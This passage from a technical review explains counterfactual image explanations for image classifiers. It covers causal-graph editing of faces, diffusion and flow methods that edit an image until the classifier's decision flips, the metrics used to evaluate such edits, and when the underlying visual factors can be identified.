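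Step 3 departs from the standard procedure of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs. His procedure begins with abduction, which means inferring the unobserved influences on this particular person, such as a tendency to go grey early, and keeping them fixed. In the networks of Parafita and Vitrià, such an influence is only a random number, and the rule that turns it into a hair colour is partly arbitrary, so they draw a new number. The result describes people who share this person's unaffected factors and is less informative about this individual.

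They found no image generator that could carry out step 4. CausalGAN starts from random noise and a list of factor values, so its output may look nothing like the original person. Fader Networks and AttGAN start from the photograph, but their image quality dropped as more factors changed together, and propagating a change often alters several factors. Their training also penalises unrealistic images, which discourages rare combinations of factors. Such a generator may fail to add a moustache to a woman, or may make her look less like a woman, and the classifier's response would then be weak evidence of how a moustache affects its decision.

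Parafita and Vitrià therefore tested their method on 3D Shapes, which has 480,000 computer-made pictures of an object in a coloured room. It contains every combination of six factors, so they could look up the altered picture instead of generating it. They selected pictures so that some factors depended on others, adjusted each picture's brightness according to its floor and wall colours, and trained a classifier to predict a hidden "type" that influenced the floor colour.

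They explained one misclassified picture by sampling 100 altered versions for each possible value of each factor. Only changing the floor colour corrected the average prediction, so they concluded that the floor colour had caused the error. Part of this effect could come from brightness, which changes with the floor colour, although changing brightness alone did not correct the error. The example demonstrates the procedure but doesn't solve the problem of generating faces, and one picture is not enough to judge how reliable the procedure is.

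### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, chose isolated changes. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define its causal concept effect as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where f(I) is the classifier's score for image I and E is the average over images. The "do" again marks an intervention, and the definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same.

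Leaving out the "do" gives a comparison between images that happen to contain the concept and images that don't. Confounded training data distort this comparison. In one experiment, a classifier distinguished horizontal from vertical bars, and 60% of the horizontal bars but only 40% of the vertical ones were red. With equal numbers of each, a perfect classifier that ignores colour gives "horizontal" an average score of 0.6 among red bars and 0.4 among green ones, so colour appears to have an effect of 0.2. Goyal and colleagues measured an apparent effect of 0.21, but the scores did not change when they recoloured the bars.

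They repeated the test with a gender classifier for CelebA faces and blond hair as the concept. To estimate the effect without recolouring images by hand, they trained a variational autoencoder on the concept and class labels and used it to generate pairs of images that were meant to differ only in whether the hair was blond.

| Training data | Reference effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Comparison without intervention |
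|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of horizontal and 40% of vertical bars red | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars red | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 60% of women and 40% of men blond | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 99% of women and 1% of men blond | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

In the more extreme datasets, the classifiers learned to use colour, but the comparison without intervention still overstated how much they relied on it. The reference effect comes from exact recolouring for the bars, but from another image editor, StarGAN, for the faces. The agreement on faces is weaker evidence because both generators could have changed makeup along with the hair.

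TCAV, the concept-ranking method that Bjøru and colleagues also tested, gave colour its maximum score of 1.0 for a bar classifier that ignored colour. In the classifier's training set, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. TCAV does not measure the size of an effect, but a maximum score for a factor the classifier ignored is still misleading.

Entanglement can distort the generated pairs too, for example if the generator adds cars to a street when asked for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that changing the class itself has a large effect and that changing a meaningless random label has almost none. On coloured digits, changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimate is badly wrong, but an estimate that passes both could still be wrong.

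### Auditing a classifier of attractiveness

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma describe ImageCFGen, which can make both kinds of change. An encoder E and a generator G reconstruct a photograph x as usual, but both also receive the attributes a. A separate model of the causal graph turns a into the new attributes a_c, and the altered image is G(E(x, a), a_c). As its version of abduction, ImageCFGen keeps the latent code fixed to preserve what the attributes do not describe, such as the pose and background.

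They audited a CelebA classifier that labels faces "attractive". In their graph for hair colour, skin and fringes, no attribute affects another, so changing one alone gives the same result as also propagating its effects. Giving people black hair flipped 10% of the decisions, and 59% of those flips were towards "attractive". Adding pale skin as well raised these figures to 18% and 94%.

They drew arrows from age to grey hair, glasses and a receding hairline, and estimated the strength of each effect from the CelebA labels. They measured bias as Denton and colleagues did, using a signed average of flips, which here is positive if more faces flip to "attractive" than away from it. Making young faces old gave −0.136, and making old faces young gave 0.087. The classifier is therefore biased towards youth together with its usual signs. The figures don't show how much of the bias comes from hair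 or glasses, because there is no comparison with changing age alone.

### Do the images respect the graph?

A correct list of attributes is useful only if the generator draws them. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of generator on small CelebA images, using a graph in which age and gender affect beards and baldness. Separate classifiers checked whether each altered face showed the attributes implied by the graph. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms.

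The best model overall was a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of latent codes. It scored 0.95 for changing gender, 0.65 for age, 0.61 for baldness and 0.44 for beards. When age was changed, however, all three models scored only about 0.02 on whether baldness matched the graph.

These low scores may come from how the models draw or recognise baldness rather than from a failure to carry the effect of age into the image. The hierarchical VAE also scored only 0.05 on baldness after a change of beard, which should not affect baldness. Melistas and colleagues attribute the low scores to the rarity of bald people in the data.

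*Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds a small trainable network to Stable Diffusion, a pretrained text-to-image model. On the same CelebA benchmark, its images were far more realistic, and its unedited reconstructions were much closer to the originals. Its scores for the requested changes improved less. It scored 0.52 for beards, but its score of 0.59 for both age and baldness was slightly below the hierarchical VAE's. The VAE had extra training against attribute classifiers, which left visible artefacts and may have raised its scores.

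The paper also shows that whether a bearded woman is the right result depends on which factor the auditor changed. Under the graph, changing a bearded man's gender should also remove his beard, but adding a beard to a woman should leave her gender unchanged. When a beard was added to a woman, a basic version of *Causal-Adapter* gave her masculine features, while the full version produced a woman with a beard.

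*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of editing CelebA faces with the same pretrained model, Stable Diffusion 3. One recovers the noise that would generate a photograph, then regenerates the image with new attributes. The other moves the photograph directly towards the new attributes. In the table, a high F1 score means the requested change appeared, and a low distance means the face stayed close to the original.

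| Method and measure | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the noise: F1 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Recovering the noise: distance | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Direct editing: F1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Direct editing: distance | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Direct editing preserved the person much better but almost never produced baldness, so its small distance for baldness mostly reflects failed edits. The F1 scores cover only the attribute the researchers set, not the effects that should follow from it. Neither measure detected a serious fault in another model, which the researchers had trained from scratch. That model gave many different people nearly the same altered face.

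Diffusion models can also cause changes that the causal graph rules out when they use guidance, a technique that makes requested attributes more visible. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the attribute values and one without, and exaggerates the difference. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that using a single guidance setting exaggerates every attribute. Making a smiling woman older could therefore broaden her smile, even if the graph has no arrow from age to smiling. They instead use one setting for the attributes that should change and another for those that should stay the same, which reduced unintended changes in photographs and medical images.

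*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares isolated and propagated changes with a correlated change, which updates every associated factor regardless of the direction of the causal arrow. For our young face, a correlated change to grey hair would also increase age. The score would fall to 0.27, and an auditor would wrongly attribute the flip to the hair alone.

In their chest X-rays, age affects fluid around the lungs, and both affect lung volume. Changing the fluid altered the patient's apparent age by about 10 years with correlated changes, but by less than 4 years with isolated or propagated changes. In about 30% of images, however, even isolated and propagated changes to lung volume wrongly added or removed fluid. The generator had entangled the two factors even though the causal graph was correct.

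### When the graph is wrong or disputed

Ibrahim and colleagues also reversed the arrows in a graph for coloured digits. Propagated changes then did about as badly as the worse of the other two methods in each test. *Causal-Adapter* tested a graph with only one wrong arrow, using drawings of a pendulum, a light and a shadow. After the light moved, the error in the shadow's length was 0.05 with the correct graph, 0.10 with the wrong arrow and 0.24 with no graph. A slightly wrong graph may be better than none, at least in a simple physical scene.

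Even a correct graph may not determine what would happen to one person. Suppose half of young people and half of old people wear glasses. Age may have no effect on who wears glasses, or everyone who wears them when young may stop as they age while everyone else starts. Both possibilities fit the same data and graph, but they have opposite implications for whether a particular young person would wear glasses when old. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) shows that data and a causal graph do not determine the altered image either.

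Further assumptions can settle simple cases. Vishnubhatla and colleagues explain that when each factor is a single number, it is enough to assume that its hidden influence always pushes it in the same direction, provided the graph is correct and the hidden influences are independent. This would rule out everyone switching. The assumption doesn't carry over easily to images, which have thousands of dimensions.

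Researchers usually draw the causal graph themselves. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), a vision-language model instead uses an image and its description to propose the factors and the arrows between them, then selects which factors to change. This saves work, but if the model proposes a false arrow, the altered images will show an effect that does not exist.

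People can also disagree about whether an arrow belongs in the graph. Dash and colleagues left out CelebA's "Male" label because they would have had to model changing social conventions. They criticise an earlier graph that had arrows from gender to smiling and to narrow eyes.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) goes further and argues that social categories such as race and gender often cannot be changed like ordinary variables. If a person's race consists partly of her ancestry, her upbringing and how others treat her, it is unclear who "the same person, but of another race" would be. Whether changing her race would have changed the decision may then have no true or false answer, even with a more accurate graph.

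This objection applies most strongly to propagated changes, which require an account of everything that follows from a person's race or gender. An auditor can still follow the advice of Denton and colleagues and change only a visible feature, such as hair length, but should then report the result as an effect of hair length rather than of gender.

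## Diffusion and flow models: changing the whole image until the decision flips

With a causal graph, an auditor changes a chosen factor and checks whether the decision changes. In most recent methods, the auditor instead chooses the decision, and a generative model changes whatever it has to in the image until the classifier gives that decision. The auditor doesn't need to name a factor, learn a latent direction or draw a graph. However, the new image may differ from the original in several ways at once, so the viewer has to guess which of them mattered.

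### From noise to a new decision

A diffusion model learns to reverse each step of a process that adds random noise to photographs in many small steps until only noise is left. Once trained, it can start from fresh noise and produce a new picture step by step.

A flow model learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which a point should move to get from noise, at time t = 0, to an image, at t = 1. In flow matching, a common training method, researchers draw random noise z₀ and a real image z₁ and pick a point on the straight line between them, (1 − t) × z₀ + t × z₁. The network learns to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀ from that point. Many lines pass near each point, so the network learns their average velocity. Running the flow backwards turns an image into noise. Diffusion and flow models can both work on pixels or on latent codes.

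To explain a classifier f, researchers look for an image x′ that makes this sum small:

L_class(f(x′), target) + λ × distance(x, x′).

The first term falls as the classifier's prediction moves towards the target class. The second keeps x′ close to the original image x, and λ sets its weight. The generative model keeps x′ realistic by steering the search towards images like those it was trained on.

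In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) combine these parts and apply them to photographs of the retina. They add noise to a photograph for half of the model's 1,000 steps, which leaves some of its structure in place. The model then removes the noise. At every step of the removal, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target class, and the distance term pulls it back towards the original.

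Flow models can change an image more directly. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) steer a photograph's pixels towards a chosen class with a velocity that depends on that class. They report that this takes much less computation than using GANs or diffusion models.

### Class-related and residual information

*LeapFactual* treats a latent code as a mixture of class-related information c and residual information r. For a handwritten digit, c is which digit it is and r is the handwriting style. An ideal counterfactual image changes c and keeps r.

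Ordinary optimisation searches a latent code in which c and r are entangled. It follows the gradient of the sum above, which passes back through both the classifier and the generator. The gradient can shrink almost to zero on the way, stalling the search before the decision flips. Having many classes makes this worse, because the path from a 2 to a 9 may pass through regions that belong to other digits. A successful search usually stops just past the classifier's boundary. If that boundary is slightly wrong, the classifier may classify the image as a 6 even though it lacks the features of a real 6.

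Conditional generators avoid the search because they receive the class as a separate input. The latent code only has to hold r, and replacing the class changes c in one step. But they offer no continuous path between classes, so the user cannot stop near the boundary. A new classifier also often requires a new generator.

*LeapFactual* links the two kinds of code with a flow whose velocity v(t, z, c) depends on the class c that the classifier assigned. Training minimises

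‖v(t, z, c) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²,

where z₁ is the code of an image in class c, z₀ is random noise and z is a point between them. Running the flow backwards with the image's own class is called lifting, and it strips out the class-related information. Running it forwards with the target class is called landing, and it puts the new class in.

The paper proves that, under ideal training, lifting loses exactly the information in c, leaving nothing about the class in the lifted code. Even then, c covers everything that distinguishes images in one class from those in another, so a leap from "sick" to "healthy" may also remove spots that merely accompany the yellowing.

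### The algorithm, with an example

The method goes through these steps:

1. Encode the photograph and record its current class.
2. Lift the code with the current class and land it with the target class, using a small step size such as 0.1. Each such leap replaces only part of the class information, which the paper calls blending.
3. Generate the image, run the classifier on it, and repeat step 2 with the new current class for a set number of leaps.
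4. If desired, make further leaps in which the landing step is larger than the lifting step. This is called injection.
5. Generate the final image.

In a simplified example, the code is a single number, the sum of a class part and a residual part. The class part is 2 for the original class and −2 for the target class, the residual is 0.2, and the decision flips when the code crosses 0. The code starts at 2.2. One full leap would take it to −1.8, with the residual unchanged. With a step size of 0.1, each leap removes 0.1 × 2 and adds 0.1 × (−2), so the code falls by 0.4. After six leaps it is −0.2 and the decision has flipped. The current class is now the target class, so lifting removes exactly what landing adds and the code stops moving.

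Injection moves the code further. If the lifting step is 0 and the landing step is 0.1, each leap adds −0.2, and five leaps bring the code to −1.2. The image is then a more typical member of the target class.

The method needs only the classifier's labels, so a person could even take the classifier's place. The image generator can stay the same for every classifier, but the flow needs separate training on each classifier's labels. This training took 80 seconds for digits and 22 hours for large face images.

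### Digits, galaxies and faces

The first test used a version of MNIST that comes with software for measuring each digit's shape. The table shows how often the classifier predicted the target digit, and the average relative difference in shape between the altered image and the reconstruction.

| | Optimisation | Conditional generator | Blending only | Blending and injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
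| Classified as the target digit | 82.8% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Difference in stroke thickness | 17% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| Difference in area | 25% | 26% | 17% | 23% |
| Difference in slant | 437% | 346% | 250% | 331% |

Blending preserved the handwriting best, but not completely. The change in slant is smaller than the figures suggest, because a relative difference becomes very large when the original digit is almost upright. Still, slant is part of the residual information, which should have stayed the same.

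The second test used photographs of galaxies in ten classes. A weak classifier, trained on a fifth of the data, was about 81% accurate, and a strong one, trained on all of it, was about 85% accurate. Blending flipped the weak classifier's decision 98% of the time, but the strong classifier assigned the new class to only 47% of the images. After 25 injection leaps, that rose to 82%, while the images' structural similarity to the originals, which is 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

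The paper calls the injected images "reliable", meaning that they look like real members of the target class. An auditor may prefer the images without injection, because they show where the weak classifier changes its decision, including where it does so wrongly. Injection moves the image away from those places. The injected images are better for training. Adding them to the training data raised the weak classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding the images without injection lowered it to 79.7%.

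For faces, the researchers used CLIP in place of a human judge to label pictures "face" or "smiling face". Ten leaps produced the target label for 95.7% of 1,024 faces, and twenty leaps did so for 99.3%.

### When the classifier and the generator pull apart

In methods that use the classifier's gradient, the generative model moves the image towards something natural while the gradient moves it towards the target class, and these directions may conflict. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the part of the gradient that opposes the generative model from the rest.

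They start from a mixture of 60% latent code and 40% noise and follow a flow model for 20 steps. At each step, the flow gives a velocity v, and the classifier gives a force u, the direction that most quickly reduces its error for the target class. If the angle between u and v is 90 degrees or less, they keep all of u. Otherwise they split it into a part along the line of v, written u∥, and a part at right angles to it, u⊥, and use

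u⊥ + (1 − β) × u∥, with β = −cos(u, v)/0.5,

where cos(u, v) is the cosine of the angle between them and β cannot exceed 1. For v = (1, 0) and u = (−0.2, 0.98), the cosine is −0.2 and β is 0.4. The opposing part shrinks from −0.2 to −0.12, and the 0.98 stays as it is. If the cosine is −0.5 or lower, the opposing part disappears.

In the experiments, this rule kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part. For smile edits, the researchers compared the rule with keeping all of the opposing part and with removing all of it. They measured realism by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better.

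| Treatment of the opposing part | Decisions flipped | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 99.7% | 4.47 |
| Remove all of it | 95.6% | 3.66 |
| Reduce it by β | 99.6% | 2.18 |

CLEAR also limits where the image can change. A heatmap for the target class selects the most relevant 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for animals. The method keeps the largest connected patch, widens it slightly and updates it at every step. At the end, it copies the original pixels back everywhere outside the patch, so nothing there can differ. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the patch was the right one.

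On faces, CLEAR ran 2.5 times as fast as *MaskDiME* (2026), a diffusion method that also uses the classifier's gradients to limit the edited region. It ran 58 times as fast as DiME, which introduced guided diffusion into this field in 2022.

Much of DiME's computation goes into removing noise. Classifiers are trained on clean pictures, but a diffusion model's picture is noisy until the end, so DiME has to finish removing the noise at every step before it can use the classifier. Later methods estimate the clean picture in one go, which is fast but inaccurate. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stays at a single noise level of 40% and uses a flow-based network that predicts a clean picture directly. It corrects the noisy image up to 15 times and stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 0.85.

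FiRe was about three times as fast as *MaskDiME* and made 1,000 face images in 6.4 minutes, though its network needs 8 to 20 hours of training for each dataset. The noise level determines how much the image can change. At 20% noise, only 87% of decisions flipped. At 80%, nearly all did, but the FID rose from 1.98 to 12.6. Stopping early avoided unnecessary changes, reducing the average number of facial attributes that changed from 1.42 to 1.22.

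### Diseased retinas and elongated galaxies

Ilanchezian and colleagues studied a classifier that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, with 92.4% accuracy. They varied λ, the weight on keeping the changed image close to the original, and counted the images for which the classifier's decision did not flip.

| λ | Healthy to diseased: not flipped | Diseased to healthy: not flipped |
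|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.1% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6% |

Adding a few lesions is enough to make a healthy retina count as diseased, but making a diseased one count as healthy requires removing nearly all of them. At λ = 0.2, the lesions disappeared from all but the most extreme cases, but the pattern of blood vessels also changed heavily. The researchers chose λ = 0.5 as a compromise. Specialists found the altered photographs hard to tell from real ones. When asked to pick the altered image out of three, they were right 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

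*Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (Cao, Krieger and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier that produces its own counterfactual images. Its encoder splits the latent code into a class-dependent part and a class-independent part. An invertible flow maps the class-dependent part to a space where each type of galaxy forms a cluster, and the nearest cluster centre determines the class. To flip the decision, the method moves the image's point in this space across the decision boundary, runs the flow backwards and generates the new image.

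The classifier was about 80% accurate overall but only 41% accurate on disturbed galaxies, which have no regular shape. Turning a round galaxy into a cigar-shaped one stretched it and left the background unchanged. But for spiral galaxies, the altered image looked almost the same as the original because the encoder had discarded the fine structure of the arms. This failure doesn't lower the average structural similarity of 0.96, because an image with no visible change scores very high.

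### One flip, several changes

A counterfactual image of this kind shows only that one particular combination of changes reverses the decision. When Ilanchezian and colleagues edited images of healthy retinas to look diseased, the new images showed various lesions, including tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding, and white or yellow deposits. If several of these appear in one image, that image doesn't show whether the bleeding alone would have reversed the decision.

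Leaf A from the opening section shows why several factors tend to change together. All three of its factors start at 1, and the sum inside the sigmoid is 3.5. Measured by straight-line distance between factor values, the smallest change that brings the sum to zero lowers spots and yellowing to 0.15 each and size to 0.79. The viewer sees a smaller leaf with fewer spots and less yellow. But the change in size accounts for only 3% of the fall in the sum, and removing the spots and yellowing completely would have flipped the decision with no change in size.

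The factors can't be ranked by how much they visibly change, either. In practice, methods measure distance in pixels or in the features of a vision network. A factor that affects few pixels may therefore change a great deal while adding little distance, even if the classifier gives it little weight. To separate the factors, an auditor would have to undo one change at a time and run the classifier again, which requires control over single factors that this approach lacks.

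Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, similarly criticize the leading methods for often having no way to show which of their changes influenced the classifier.

### Recovering the factors

Sobieski and Biecek looked for latent directions that flip the classifier's decision on many images. They used a diffusion autoencoder, which stores the main content of a picture in a short code, typically of 512 numbers, and the fine details in a separate noise code. They made many small random changes to one photograph's short code, generated an image from each changed code, and recorded the classifier's score for that image and its visual distance from the original. They then trained a small network to predict both values from the short code.

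The gradient of this small network gives a "g-direction", along which the combined loss changes fastest. Its second derivatives give several "h-directions", along which the loss curves most. The g-direction came from one photograph, using only the classifier's outputs, but it could flip decisions across the whole dataset. The h-directions worked on fewer images but produced more varied changes. They are at right angles to one another in the code, which should make them alter different properties, but this doesn't guarantee that each one changes a single visible factor. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the directions for real attributes usually overlap.

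Bender and colleagues (2026) group this method with *LeapFactual* and others that give a single direction per classifier, and they consider such directions too entangled to analyse a model precisely. That description fits this method's main direction but overlooks its h-directions. Their own method, which edits one catalogue direction at a time, is also fast. On synthetic pictures of squares, it made about 48 images a second, compared with 0.02 for the slower search they had published a year earlier. But when they used the images to retrain a faulty classifier, retraining removed 77% of the classifier's errors with the faster method and 91% with the slower one.

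Limiting the edited region, as CLEAR and FiRe do, prevents changes elsewhere. This can show that changing the mouth alone was enough to flip a smile detector's decision. But one region can hold several factors, such as wrinkles and makeup around the eyes, and a factor such as lighting isn't confined to one region.

The slower search, called the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), comes from a 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues. It makes several counterfactual images of the same photograph and prevents each new one from repeating the changes in the earlier ones. If the first image removes a bow tie, the next has to keep it and change something else, such as a hat. For a classifier of blond hair, one image darkened the hair and another changed features associated with gender, which showed that the classifier relied on both.

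They measured the variety of two counterfactual images as

1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ list the changes in 40 facial attributes. The value is 0 if both images change the same attributes in the same proportions and 1 if they have no change in common. For the blond-hair classifier, SCE scored 0.76, and the three older methods scored between 0.39 and 0.52. Usually only one or two distinct images were possible per photograph. Each can still combine several changes, but comparing them helps an auditor find alternative routes to the same flip, including cases where two factors are each enough.

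*DifCluE* (2025) produces varied images by dividing each class into clusters of similar latent codes and moving the image towards each cluster in turn. Each cluster is a typical combination of factors, so these images may also change several factors at once. Oueslati and colleagues return to named factors, building the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of concepts that a user can switch on or off. Their method accounts for correlations between features, so switching one concept on may bring others with it.

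### What the evaluation measures leave out

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) sorts the usual measures into validity, closeness and realism. An edited image can score well on all of them even when several factors have changed.

| Measure | What it checks | How it can miss extra changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Whether the decision changed | Any mixture of changes can flip it |
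| Pixel or perceptual distance | How different the two images are | Several small changes can cost less than one large one |
| Face similarity | Whether the person looks the same | Makeup can change without altering identity |
| FID | Whether the altered images resemble real ones as a group | A realistic face can differ from the original in many ways |
| Number of attributes changed | How many labelled attributes differ | It cannot count factors without a label |

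The number of attributes changed comes closest to testing whether an edit changed only one factor. For smile edits on high-quality faces, it averaged 1.30 for CLEAR and 1.22 for FiRe, so at least some edits changed something besides the smile.

The 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues instead measures sparsity, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the average change in the other attributes to the largest change. Suppose one of 40 attributes changes by 1, four others change by 0.8 and the rest stay the same. The average change over the other 39 is 0.08, so the sparsity is 0.92. This is close to the maximum of 1, even though five attributes changed substantially and any of them could have flipped the decision.

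Some measures reward opposite things. Correlation difference measures whether the attributes that change together are also correlated in the training data. If smiling and makeup are correlated there, an edit that changes only the smile can score worse than one that also adds makeup. In the smile test in *CLEAR*, *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) had the best correlation difference but changed nearly twice as many attributes as CLEAR. An auditor who wants an isolated change should prefer the method that changes fewer attributes.

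*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that combining several measures did not improve predictions of how people rated the explanations, and often made the predictions worse.

### Flips without a visible factor

A high flip rate can also come from adversarial changes, which reverse the decision without altering anything a person would notice. Working in a latent space doesn't rule them out. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports that following the classifier's gradient through an autoencoder's latent space produced only imperceptible changes, while running a diffusion model in that space produced more meaningful ones. The method also filters the classifier's gradient patch by patch, keeping only the parts that agree with the diffusion model's information about the target class.

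Checking whether a flip carries over to a second classifier, as Bender and Morik did, can detect adversarial flips. Bender and colleagues had already applied this test in 2025 to a smile classifier whose training photographs often had a copyright tag in the corner when the person was smiling. They also used the images to retrain the classifier and measured how many of its errors disappeared. ACE, one of the methods compared, starts with an adversarial search and uses a diffusion model to make the changes more meaningful. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME.

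| Method | Decisions flipped | Flips that carried over | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 38% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 70% |

DiME flipped 88.5% of the decisions, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the second classifier, so about 11% of all its images flipped both. The result depends on the task, since 91% of DiME's flips carried over for an ordinary smile classifier without the tags. The main tests in *CLEAR* and *FiRe* don't include this check, so their flip rates of nearly 100% could include some adversarial flips. The check can also reject a non-adversarial change that only just crosses the first classifier's boundary, because that change may not cross the second one's.

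To guard against adversarial changes, SCE searches with a smoother imitation of the classifier, which has fewer of the small irregularities that such changes exploit. A flip still counts only if the original classifier's decision changes. On the synthetic squares, SCE flipped only 2% of decisions without the smoothing and 48.5% without the diffusion model. Only 41% of the flips made without the diffusion model carried over.

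Guidance from the ordinary retinal classifier often produced lesions that were hardly noticeable. Ilanchezian and colleagues got clear lesions with the gradient of a robust classifier, which was trained on adversarially altered images to resist such changes. But the robust classifier diagnosed less accurately, averaging 74% over healthy and diseased eyes, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier. The researchers therefore combined the two by projecting the robust gradient onto a cone around the ordinary one, which limits how far the result can point away from the ordinary gradient.

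The resulting lesions are visible and are enough to change the ordinary classifier's decision. But their appearance comes partly from the robust classifier, which may have learned different signs of the disease, so the flip doesn't show that the ordinary classifier relies on the same lesions in real patients.

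## Synthetic images with known factors: do methods and people find the right ones?

Nobody knows for certain which signs a classifier relies on in photographs of real retinas, so the altered images can't be checked against a known answer. Synthetic images allow this check because the researcher who makes them knows the value of every factor, and can change one factor exactly and measure the classifier's response. Researchers can then test whether methods recover the true factors and whether people who see an explanation can tell which factors the classifier uses.

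### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Factors are identifiable if a method is guaranteed to recover them, apart from their order and scale. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled images alone.

Suppose a generator draws leaves from two independent factors, size z₁ and yellowing z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Plotted against each other, the values form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives two new numbers,

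u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

which are also independent and normally distributed. A second generator could take u₁ and u₂, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and draw the leaf. It would produce exactly the same leaves equally often. But raising u₁ makes a leaf both larger and yellower, while raising u₂ makes it larger and less yellow.

A method given only the finished pictures can't determine which generator made them, even with more pictures. If it separates size from yellowing, its result is correct for the first generator and wrong for the second. The theorem also covers distributions that change when rotated. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many ways of mixing them leave the pictures unchanged.

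A classifier's output supplies some of the missing information. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used it to separate the α factors, which affect the decision, from the β factors, which do not. But they measured only the joint influence of all the α factors, which stays the same when two α factors are rotated into each other. Each factor the user sees could therefore still be a mixture of two properties.

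The theorem applies to arbitrary data, but real images have structure, so a method may still find the true factors if it has a suitable inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others). To test whether existing methods find them, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on seven datasets with known factors. They used six settings per method and 50 random starts per setting, for a total of more than 12,000 models.

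Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) found in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well models separated the factors. A lucky run with poor settings could easily beat an unlucky run with the best ones. Settings that had worked on another dataset beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time, and the scores available during training were of little use for judging how well a model had separated the factors. Some models separated them well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without labels.

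### Assumptions that make factors identifiable

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, asked what further assumptions would be enough to identify the factors. They start from a trained network that turns each image into a list of numbers e. They assume that the true factors z are present in e as directions, so that e = Dz for some invertible matrix D. The task is to find a matrix M for which each entry of Me depends on exactly one factor.

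Two classical techniques solve this task under strict conditions. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. It finds the factors if they are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie at right angles in e. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. It works for factors at any angle, but only if they are independent and at most one is normally distributed, because the rotation problem recurs with two normal factors.

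Real factors are often correlated. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures it learned from have dark backgrounds. Leemann and colleagues therefore proposed two approaches that ignore how often factors occur together and look at how each one changes the pixels:

- Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that small changes in different factors affect different pixels, as with a bird's wings and legs. The pixels that a factor affects can vary from image to image.
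- Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) lets the affected pixels overlap, but the changes must be at right angles. This means that multiplying the two changes pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero.

A made-up four-pixel image shows whether these assumptions rule out a rotation of the factors. Factor A brightens the first two pixels (1, 1, 0, 0), and factor B brightens the last two (0, 0, 1, 1). Apart from scale, rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives the mixtures (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). DMA rules out these mixtures because they affect the same pixels, but IMA does not, because their pixel-by-pixel products add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

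Suppose that factor A has twice the effect in a second image. The same mixtures then change the pixels by (2, 2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, −1, −1), whose products add up to 6, so IMA rejects them too. The proof for IMA therefore requires the relative strength of the factors' effects to differ between at least two images. Both proofs also require the network to ignore any change in the image that the factors could not have produced, but neither requires the factors to be independent.

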